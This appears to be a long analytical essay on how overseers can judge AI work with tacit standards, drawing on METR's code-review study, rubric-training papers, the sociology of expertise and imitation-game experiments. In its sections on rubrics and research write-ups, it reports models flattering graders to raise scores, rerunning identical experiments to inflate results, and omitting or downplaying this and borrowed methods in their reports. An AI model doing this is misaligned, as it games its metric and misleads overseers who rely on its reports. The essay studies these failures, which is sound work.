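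They reran the version that used general chatbot ratings, this time with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the training score rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer, but probably not all of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, but they did find that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

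I would still count the original result as imitation, but it happened because the model couldn't do the task. A model that can't see the story has no way to become more accurate, so training can only improve how its answers sound. The same thing could happen in a better-run project whenever a model can't do a task but can appear to have done it.

### Code that passes its tests

Software offers a more direct comparison, because a project's maintainers (the people who decide what goes into its code) can review the same code that a program has tested. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made this comparison twice. In 2025 its own staff reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks and often found that it worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because it lacked tests or had problems with formatting or general quality.

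METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports the larger comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a proposed change fixes it. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They did not know which changes came from AI and which from people.

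Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable. They approved only 68 percent of a sample of human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, so METR expressed the AI results as a share of that figure. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests.

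The tests missed functional faults in some of the rejected changes, which either did not solve the problem or broke something else while solving it. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These faults are closer to the tacit standards of the trade, although a project could write down many of its conventions if it hadn't already.

All of these changes count as metric-satisfying imitation, but the models may have been capable of better. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. METR also asked the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking its own tests, which made their reviews more lenient.

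It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Across the five models, scores based on the maintainers' judgment rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on the tests, but this difference mostly disappears among models that were the best available when they came out. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

### Training against rubrics

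Most professional work has no equivalent of a software test, so developers have started to train models on rubric scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) did this with medical and scientific questions, using a separate rubric for each question and a language model to score the answers. The trained model did better on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, than models trained on a single overall rating. This is good evidence that detailed criteria help. But HealthBench also scores answers against written criteria, so it can't show whether the answers also improved in ways that doctors would recognise but hadn't written down.

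Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a model with a much larger collection of rubrics covering writing and other open-ended tasks. In early runs, the model picked up habits such as flattering the user and praising its own answer, which raised its scores without improving the answers. The researchers noticed these habits and added a rubric to penalise them. This fix requires somebody to see and name the fault, so a fault that only a practitioner would notice could stay in the model for much longer.

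An agent can also adapt to a rubric without any training. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) sets up tasks where an agent has to learn the preferences of an AI judge whose rubric it can't see. The agent submits a way of producing outputs, such as a prompt, gets scores back and tries again until it has used a fixed allowance of scores. Current models generally improved as they received more scores. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with few scores but gained nothing from the largest allowance.

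This is learning from feedback, which is also how an apprentice learns a master's standards. Whether the result is competence or imitation depends on how good the judge is, and the experiment measured success by the judge's own scores. It does show that an agent can adapt to a secret rubric, at least if it can see its scores. Spangher and colleagues also found that written criteria can leave out much of what people prefer.

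### Research papers that the original authors rejected

Open-ended research is harder to score than code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

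The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. An overseer who checked only those things would have been impressed. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on tables had tried a few possible signals on small or artificial tests and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

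The researchers looked for signs that the agents had misrepresented their work to get a better verdict, and found nothing significant. If anything, the agents did the opposite, dropping attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Both papers also broke an explicit criterion, the conference's nine-page limit. The agents fell short mostly because they could do the parts of research that resemble engineering but not the parts that called for judgment, such as deciding when an approach needed a stronger test and when to abandon it.

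Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was honest but had little substance. Each revision made the paper easier to defend without making it a better answer to the question. Some of the study's collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to gaming the reviewer, although it didn't meet the study's definition of gaming.

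Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own way of answering the question. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, a second run of the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

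### Write-ups that overstated the results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that found less honest reporting. Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The task's explicit metric was the gain in performance over a strong existing method.

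GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both shortfalls reflect a lack of ability, which would have been easy to see if the reports had been honest.

The reports weren't honest, however. When the models struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a better score. This is the selection problem again, with a correlation of zero. The best of 10 identical runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, even though the method is no better. Both models wrote in their reasoning that repeating runs would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented the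 methods as more original than they were.

The models failed at the research and then produced results that looked like success. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, an overseer needs to know about the repeated runs, because someone who saw only the final score and a fluent description of the method would have wrongly believed there was an improvement. Epoch's researchers found the problem by checking each result themselves.

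Later models still need this kind of checking. Epoch also tried GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method during training. The model got the best score by partly rebuilding that method, but its write-up didn't say so. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its AI capabilities index.

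### Do better rubrics and stronger graders close the gap?

Developers can reply that these are failures of particular metrics, and that they can build better ones. Better metrics would help. If the correlation between score and quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 1,000 reports rises from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. With the weaker score, the overseer would have to choose from several million reports to expect one that good.

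There is also some evidence of progress. In METR's comparison, the main difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus was that more of the latter's code changes passed the tests but had poor code quality. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the code quality itself improved. Graders can also reject acceptable work, and fixing that helps too. OpenAI has pointed out that software tests are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular solution, and that these flaws become easier to detect as models improve. In a small check by METR, the tests had rejected an acceptable change for only one of 27 problems.

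The results for research are less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers found many of the right faults but listed them among many minor ones and gave them all similar weight. The reviewers were also too generous, usually recommending a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, the results don't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. A stronger grader would have to rank the faults as an expert does, and that ranking is harder to put in a rubric than the faults themselves.

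A better average score also doesn't remove rare, large errors. In the example where one report in 500 hits a quirk in the scoring, the correlation between score and quality across all reports is still 0.46, hardly worse than 0.5. If the overseer asks practitioners to check 100 reports at random, there is an 82 percent chance that none are affected. She would learn much more by having them check the highest-scoring reports, since those are the ones she will use.

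Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that adding measures helps when they cover a neglected part of the job, but not when they measure the same part more precisely. For example, 100 more tests of whether code runs correctly do little to ensure that maintainers can read it.

Sometimes a grader needs more information rather than better criteria. The reward model in the story experiment could not have scored answers for accuracy under any rubric, because it did not have the story.

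## What an overseer needs to know to judge the work

An overseer can have every document the agent had and still be unable to judge its work because she doesn't know the trade. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI agent whether her company can end a supply contract after a serious breach by the supplier. The agent writes a memo concluding that it can, quoting the termination clause correctly and citing real cases. But the company kept ordering from the supplier for two months after learning of the breach. Under English law, a party that does this may lose the right to end the contract for that breach, and the memo doesn't mention the problem. A commercial lawyer would probably ask about it early on, but the manager has never practised law and may not know to ask.

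### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that could help her. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language, which people gain by talking with its practitioners for a long time. It doesn't include the ability to do the work. Collins told Physics World that "there would be no science without interactional expertise", because managers and peer reviewers have to make decisions in areas they weren't trained in.

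*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives an example of this fluency at a high level. In 2000, after several years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors with arms 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to about the level LIGO needed. The new arms were 100 times longer, he said, so the same noise would matter 100 times less, and the rest was engineering. Collins asked if the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector. It had not, but the large detectors would have to. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he thought such noise would take hard work to fix and was not a fundamental obstacle.

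Interactional expertise helped Collins find an assumption that Barish's argument depended on, and the manager needs to do the same with her memo. But Collins was drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he couldn't show that the extra noise would be serious. It took people who could build detectors to find out, and LIGO went on to detect gravitational waves in 2015.

This expertise is also slow to acquire. Collins had spent nearly a decade with the physicists when he passed a blind test as one of them. He later tried to work out some principles of their data analysis for himself, an attempt he and Evans call futile and perhaps misguided. He never became fluent in another field, the theory of amorphous semiconductors.

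Reading is a poor substitute for this talk. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of some science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. This is a particular danger with AI agents because they explain things very clearly. After reading the memo, the manager may be able to repeat its argument but no better able to see what is missing. Collins and Evans suggest that people who claim this kind of expertise ask themselves which of a practitioner's questions they couldn't answer, and whether those gaps matter for what they want to say. The manager could try this with a lawyer before relying on her own reading.

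### How a manager might judge the memo

People also judge experts without being fluent in their field. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) lists several ways of doing so, and the manager would learn something different from each.

She could use the everyday judgment people apply to salespeople and politicians, based on demeanour and apparent honesty. Collins and colleagues consider this too unreliable to count as a contribution to a technical question. It is probably even less reliable for an agent's memo than for a person's, because a human adviser who doesn't know enough may hesitate, while an agent can write just as confidently when it has the law wrong.

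Local discrimination uses knowledge of the particular people and circumstances involved. Residents near the Sellafield nuclear plant in England, for example, doubted its operators' reassurances because they knew the operators had not always been open with them. The manager's local knowledge is her best resource. She knows that her company kept placing orders, and she may know that the contract on file is an old version. If the memo gets such facts wrong, she can catch the error more easily than an outside lawyer could. But this memo leaves the orders out, and she can't tell from her local knowledge that they matter in law.

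Connoisseurship is the judgment of an experienced user or client. An architect can tell whether someone has tiled a bathroom well without being able to lay tiles. If the manager has commissioned many legal memos, she will notice when one doesn't answer the question or gives no idea of the risk. This memo would pass, since it is clear, direct and useful in form. Most of what matters about a tiled wall is visible, but a gap in legal reasoning may not show until the supplier sues.

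Downward discrimination means using a modest understanding to recognise someone who understands even less. Collins and colleagues give the example of a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists used radioactive markers to develop them. A person needs to know very little science to reject that argument. The manager could likewise reject a memo that applied the law of the wrong country. But this method can only detect someone who knows less than the judge, and current agents rarely know less about contract law than a non-lawyer does. A senior lawyer could use it much more effectively on the same memo.

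Referred expertise is experience from another field. Collins and colleagues divide it into two parts. One is technical, as when a high-energy physicist applies her knowledge to gravitational-wave detectors, and it works only if she becomes fluent in the new field. The other is a skill with people. Managers of scientists learn that someone who champions one approach will often call every rival approach hopeless, and they learn when to discount this. The purchasing manager may have learned from years of dealing with engineers to ask what would make a recommendation wrong. If she asks the agent this, it might well mention the continued orders. Her sense of when people are overselling is less likely to carry over, because she learned it from people with careers and favourite projects.

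Practitioners also judge one another by social signs, as the physicists did with the fringe paper. Collins and colleagues list several that gravitational-wave scientists used to judge experimental results, including a colleague's honesty in an earlier collaboration, past failures, personality and the prestige of the university. Most of these signs have no equivalent for an agent, but an agent can have a record of past failures. A law firm that had checked 200 of an agent's memos would know which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

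All of this assumes the manager has sent the memo to the right reviewer. After the Chernobyl accident, government scientists treated the contamination of sheep in Cumbria as a question about radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation. They left out the farmers, who knew how sheep graze on those hills. Collins and colleagues argue that experts in the field should decide which expertise a problem needs, with help from social scientists who study expertise, because field experts have sometimes got it wrong on their own. The memo might raise a tax question that neither the manager nor a contract lawyer would spot, so an overseer needs to know enough to tell when to involve someone else.

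### Whether talk without practice is enough

Collins and Evans also conjecture, more boldly, that someone who has only talked with practitioners could in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone would distinguish her from them. They offer this idea to encourage research and say it may be wrong.

In *The value of practice* (2016), Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima criticised the idea that people can gain interactional expertise through talk alone. According to *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016), their criticism holds that what people can understand about a practice depends on how they have been immersed in it, whether by only talking about it, being close enough to watch, or doing it themselves. Ribeiro and Lima argued that nobody had produced "a single example" of interactional expertise gained only by talking. Collins, for instance, had visited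 all the detectors he talked about.

The two sides also disagreed about Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as blind and severely disabled from birth but fluent in conversation. Collins and Evans had used her as evidence that people can learn about practices they can't take part in. Ribeiro and Lima replied that she had taken part in a great deal, since other people had fed, washed and carried her, and she could ask for a doctor or complain about a bad day. Collins and Evans accepted this for the sake of argument, but asked how, if not through conversation, she could understand parts of other people's lives she had never experienced.

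Their main reply is that watching a practice can speed up learning but isn't necessary for it. They note that a visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees concrete covers, steel tubes and screens, which don't explain how it works. Collins once heard in Tokyo that scattered light could not be causing a detector's unexplained noise, because people could knock the tube without affecting the output. He later told LIGO's project manager, who had believed the scattered-light explanation but then changed his mind. The project manager hadn't knocked the tube, and Collins can't remember whether he had done so himself.

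Collins and Evans's example of Francis Halzen is weaker. He directed IceCube, a neutrino detector in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice, without ever going to the South Pole. But he often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers built its parts, and Collins and Evans admit that the case isn't decisive. A blind test gave better evidence, because people who had lost their sight in early childhood answered questions well enough to pass as sighted. A decisive test would need people who had talked with practitioners as much as anyone could but had never watched them work, and such people are rare.

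Collins later refined his position, arguing that the language of tennis exists only because some people play tennis, but that a person who never plays can learn it and use it to make practical judgments. He now thinks that learning it takes a brain like ours, which evolved together with human bodies and speech, and he gave up his earlier suggestion that a lion raised among people could learn to talk about chairs. He leaves open whether a computer would need a body with senses. He also argues that talk can't teach a practice if the practitioners don't talk about it, as when soldiers avoid describing the front line to people who haven't been there, or if the practitioners talk only among themselves.

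These two conditions help show which kinds of work each side's argument fits. Collins and Evans are most convincing about work like that of lawyers, project managers and grant reviewers, who argue about their judgments constantly, so an outsider who spends enough time with them can learn a lot about what counts as good work. In law, talk even becomes harder to separate from practice, because much of the practice consists of reading, writing and arguing. Collins and colleagues admit they can't say where talk ends and practice begins in a field like literary criticism.

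Ribeiro and Lima are more convincing about work that depends on cues people see or feel but rarely describe. Nobody had words for how much grease Checkhov's thread needed, and Sue could not tell which changes in slope to measure until Ann pointed at them. An overseer of such work should at least watch it, and preferably try it. Even the purchasing manager might learn something from sitting in on a contract dispute, since lawyers may not think to tell her how a judge reacts to a weak argument.

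### When the work no longer trains people

Both sides expect people to gain the most expertise by doing the work, and automation can take that opportunity away. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn skills at work, described this in *Shadow Learning* (2019). Over two years he compared open and robotic surgery at five sites, and he also interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

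In open surgery, a senior surgeon needs an assistant. A trainee starts with simple tasks, such as holding tissue out of the way, and does more of the operation as she improves. A surgeon using a robot controls the instruments from a console and needs much less help, so trainees in robotic surgery spent much of their time watching. Only a minority became competent through what Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training, rehearsed a great deal outside real operations, and operated near the limits of their ability with little supervision. Hospital norms and policies discouraged these practices, but nobody punished them.

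Trainees lost practice because the surgeon no longer needed their help, even though the robot made no decisions and did not replace the surgeon. A law firm whose agents write the first drafts may also deprive its junior lawyers of practice, and in ten years it could lack senior lawyers who know what a good draft requires. But Beane studied whether trainees learned to operate, not whether they could judge someone else's operation, so some of those who only watched may have become good judges of surgery.

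People who already have the expertise may also lose it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when she would lose her ability to sense a strategic omission. The worry is plausible, but the article has no data on such lawyers.

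Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the fullest case for the claim central to their paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents stop gathering evidence and solving problems for themselves, and so lose the abilities that supervision requires. This is a position paper that reviews other people's studies and reports no new data.

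The studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite support parts of this claim. In one, which gives direct evidence about agents, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption is a serious mistake, given how much passing code METR's maintainers would have rejected. Other studies report weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, or reduced brain connectivity while they write essays with it. Mitchell and colleagues call the brain evidence "initial", and they also rely on developers' own accounts of how dull it is to supervise agents.

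These findings don't show that months of overseeing agents make people worse at it. A developer who skips a check may still know how to do it. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same overseers without AI before and after a long period of supervising agents, and compare them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, developers use the approvals as training data, and the next agent produces more plans of that kind. Each step is plausible, and Wen and colleagues showed that training can raise approval without improving correctness, but no one has observed the whole loop.

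Their remedies are worth trying even if the loss of skill turns out to be small. Overseers could regularly do the work without AI, or write down their own view before they see the agent's. A lawyer who first listed the points a termination memo should cover would be much more likely to notice if one was missing.

### How much practice an overseer needs

*The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a simple model of how much practice would keep an overseer's skill from fading. Let *π* be the share of cases in which the AI fails, *φ* how much skill a person gains from working through a failure, and *γ* how much she loses on a case that she leaves to the AI. If she works actively on a share *h* of cases, her skill holds steady when *φπh* = *γ*(1 − *h*), which gives

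*h = γ / (φπ + γ)*

As the AI's failures become rarer, *h*, the share of cases the overseer must work on, rises towards 1. Suppose each case she neglects reduces her skill by a tenth of what she gains from a failure. She must then work on 50 percent of cases if the AI fails 10 percent of the time, but on 91 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time.

This assumes that she learns only from failures. The paper also finds that if checking a correct output teaches her something, a more reliable AI still requires more practice, unless correct outputs teach as much as failures. But if a correct output teaches half as much as a failure, the required share rises only from about 15 to 17 percent. So how she checks matters a great deal. A lawyer who works out the answer before reading a sound memo may learn almost as much from it as from a bad one, while someone who skims it and clicks "approve" probably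 learns nothing.

The same paper cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when an AI suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. This shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead people as they make a judgment, which is a separate problem from losing skill over time.

### Why rare errors make vigilance expensive

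Even a competent overseer needs a reason to look carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's analysis of what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI system is nearly always right, a careful reviewer rarely finds an error, so it costs more to motivate her to keep looking. A company may rationally prefer to delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

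Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the argument. The AI makes an error with probability *p*. A reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), at a personal cost of *c*(*e*). If the company can't observe her effort and pays her *R* for each output that ends up correct, she works until

*R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)*

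The left side is what a little more effort earns her, and the right side is the burden of that extra effort. Since *p* multiplies the reward, *R* has to grow as *p* shrinks.

If *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = $100 × *e*², catching half of the errors in the agent's memos takes her $25 worth of effort per memo. The table shows the payments that would persuade her to do it.

| Share of memos with an error | Payment for each correct memo | Bonus for each planted error she corrects |
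|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $2,000 |

Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated payments based only on accuracy can't avoid the problem, although the cost may grow more slowly. In their solution, shown in the last column, the company deliberately puts errors into a small share of the outputs, here 5 percent, and pays the reviewer a bonus when she corrects one. Her chance of earning it no longer depends on how often the AI fails. In this example, the bonuses cost an average of $50 per memo, however reliable the agent becomes.

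The model leaves out professional pride and fear of being sued, which also keep reviewers careful. Its assumption that someone can tell whether each output was correct is a bigger problem for work with tacit standards. A company can easily plant a wrong date in a memo, but a reviewer who hunts for wrong dates may still miss that a memo omits the continued orders. To plant that kind of omission, the company needs a lawyer who understands it, so planting errors can keep an overseer alert but can't supply the expertise needed to judge the work.

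There is some evidence that people respond this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in the study left the confident cases to the AI and gave the uncertain ones to people. This works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but an overseer can't assume that the tone of a memo is a good guide to the memo's accuracy.

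In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task and when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output. A manager with this skill might let an agent summarise contracts on its own but send every question about ending a contract to a lawyer. She could learn where to draw that line from how the agent did on past memos, as long as a lawyer had checked them.

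### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include helping a court to research and interpret the law, but an ordinary company's memo about a supply contract would probably fall outside them. Neither article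 requires overseers to be able to do the work themselves, or to practise it without AI to stay competent.

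## Blind tests judged by practitioners

An overseer who can't judge an agent's work can show it to practitioners next to a person's work, without telling them which is which. The practitioners already know the trade's standards, so nobody has to write them down first. One well-developed test of this kind is the imitation game, which Collins and Evans began using in 2004 to measure interactional expertise, or fluency in a field's language.

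### How the imitation game works

The game is based on the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. In its simplest form, three people sit apart and type messages. The judge belongs to the group under study, such as active Christians. One of the other players is also an active Christian and answers as herself, while the third player is not but answers as if he were. The judge writes the questions, sees both answers together and has to say who is pretending. Researchers can then put the same questions to many new pretenders and show the answers to new judges.

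Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Groups and Individuals*, call the players "proxy researchers". The organisers advise the players on the form of their questions, for instance to ask for reasons, but the players choose the content.

*Imitaatiopeli vuorovaikutuksellisen asiantuntemuksen ja yhteiskunnallisten jakojen tutkimusvälineenä* (Arminen and Simonen, 2015) gives an example from a game among students in Helsinki. A Christian judge asked the players what grace meant to them and whether people could misuse it. The first player replied that people can't misuse grace because it comes only from God. The second said that grace meant always being able to try again, and that people misuse it if they accept it without really wanting to put their lives right. The judge was certain that the first player was pretending.

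That player's answer is sensible, and it would probably pass a checklist written by an outsider. The judge needed only a sense of what a fellow Christian would know and an outsider might not, and the ability to recognise a good answer. This did not require a checklist or a theory of how Christians talk about grace. Insiders' own questions can therefore test standards that nobody has listed.

The game is easier for pretenders when the group is varied, because many different answers seem plausible. Lamont's panellists found more agreement about good work in history than in literary studies, so an agent that passed as a literary scholar might have shown less than one that passed as a historian.

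### Scoring the judges

Collins and Evans's score, the identification ratio, is

*identification ratio = (right judgments − wrong judgments) / all judgments*

The identification ratio is 1 if the judges are always right and about 0 if they are guessing. The researchers also run the game in reverse, with a judge from outside the group and a member who pretends not to belong. The same calculation gives what they call the chance ratio. The identification ratio minus the chance ratio measures how closed the group is to outsiders.

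The table gives some of Collins and Evans's results, as Arminen and Simonen report them.

| Topic | Outsiders pretending to belong (identification ratio) | Members pretending not to belong (chance ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour blindness | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Perfect pitch | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Blindness | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Religion | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Gender | 0.16 | 0.10 |

If every judge makes a choice, a ratio of 0.33 means the judges are right about 67 percent of the time, and 0.73 means about 87 percent.

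Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, started with colour blindness and perfect pitch because the two cases differ so much in how often people hear the other group talk. Colour-blind people grow up among people who constantly talk about colours, and judges with normal colour vision could hardly tell when a colour-blind person was pretending to share it. Most people have spent little time discussing music with someone who has perfect pitch, and judges with perfect pitch usually caught those pretending to have it. The researchers concluded that people can pass as full members of a group if they are well socialised in its language, but not otherwise.

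Collins took the test himself in gravitational-wave physics. One physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist. This gives an identification ratio of −2/9, or −0.22.

The result is impressive, but all nine judges read the same two sets of answers, so the test compares Collins with only one physicist. The organisers also had to restrict the game. They banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised the players' PhDs, and someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Collins's *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* describes a later test in which another physicist wrote eight questions and Collins's marks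 compared well with those of several people in the field. That test also included other kinds of physicists and other sociologists, whose marks help to show whether the questions were hard enough to identify outsiders.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A judge who sees two answers side by side has to call one of them the pretender's. An overseer usually sees one piece of work at a time and may be too trusting or too suspicious. Signal-detection theory separates this bias from the ability to tell two kinds of work apart. Let *H* be the share of genuine work that a judge calls genuine, and *F* the share of imitations that she also calls genuine. Then

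*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 for a judge who can't tell genuine work from imitations, and higher for a better judge. Bias, *c*, is negative for a judge who tends to say "genuine" and positive for one who tends to say "imitation".

Suppose two lawyers each read 50 memos by other lawyers and 50 by an AI agent.

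| | Lawyers' memos called genuine | Agent's memos called genuine | Right minus wrong, over total | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Second lawyer | 33 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 0.30 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

Both lawyers are right 65 percent of the time and can tell the memos apart about equally well. But the first mistakes half of the agent's memos for a lawyer's, because when she is unsure she assumes a lawyer wrote the memo. She might only need to be told to be stricter, whereas a lawyer who can barely tell the memos apart (a *d′* near zero) would need to learn what to look for.

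### Crossing a street

*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) used these measures to study how blind and sighted people describe crossing a street. Eight blind and eight sighted people imagined approaching a junction with traffic lights and said aloud what they would notice and do. Each gave one description as themselves and another posing as a member of the other group. Judges then read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine.

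The genuine descriptions contained details that an outsider might not think of. One blind person with a guide dog described waiting until cars in the nearest lane were going straight ahead, because they would act as a shield against cars turning left. A sighted person pretending to be blind mostly described listening for traffic and the crossing's beeps.

There were three groups of judges, including orientation-and-mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around safely. The table shows each group's *d′*.

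| Judges | Number | Spotting sighted people pretending to be blind | Spotting blind people pretending to be sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 46 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 136 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges were the best at spotting sighted pretenders. The specialists averaged 13 years' experience but were not significantly better than sighted people who rarely met anyone blind. Their score fell between those of the other two groups, so the experiment may have been too small to show an advantage. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that someone who has worked alongside practitioners for years can judge the work as well as a practitioner can.

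Sighted judges could also tell when a blind person was pretending to be sighted, which Arsal and colleagues had not expected. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, so they should have passed if talk were enough. The researchers suggest that someone who has never seen may not be able to describe what seeing is like. This is evidence against Collins and Evans's stronger claims about learning from talk alone, although each pretender gave only one short description.

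The blind judges' advantage may not come entirely from knowing more about blindness. Blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words, compared with 184 for sighted people's imitations, so a judge could have done fairly well by trusting the longer ones.

Arsal and colleagues had a good reason to give everyone the same task, since some judges ask harder questions than others, but this meant the judges couldn't ask any questions. The blind judges' *d′* of 0.94 converts to an identification ratio of about 0.49 in a side-by-side comparison. Blind judges who asked their own questions had scored 0.86. The comparison is rough because the pretenders and topics were different, but it fits the idea that much of the game's power to detect pretenders comes from the questions.

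### Rock climbers question ChatGPT

In a pilot study, *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) had rock climbers play a similar game against ChatGPT-4. The climbers could ask anything they thought would distinguish the model from another climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation but fell short on experience, especially how climbing feels physically.

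Developers have replaced that model many times since. A newer one might do better even on those questions, because climbers have written a lot about sore fingers and fear of falling. If so, climbers would have found a gap in what the model could say, and training on more of their writing would have closed it, even though the model had never climbed.

Later tests have mostly measured whether a model can pass as a person in general. In an experiment reported in Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, participants talked to a person and a model and had to pick the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time. These judges would score −0.46 on Collins and Evans's formula, far enough from zero to show that they could tell the two apart but had the wrong idea of which was human. A model can therefore pass such a test even when judges can distinguish it from a person.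 The judges didn't need to know any trade, so we can't infer from the result whether GPT-4.5 could have fooled a climber or a lawyer.

Easy conversations are also poor tests. Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025) compared telephone service calls handled by AI voice agents with calls between people in *The Conversational Action Test*. They argue that the way agents pass for human on such calls shows the limits of testing behaviour in routine tasks. A caller who only wants to book an appointment has little reason to ask a question that would expose the agent.

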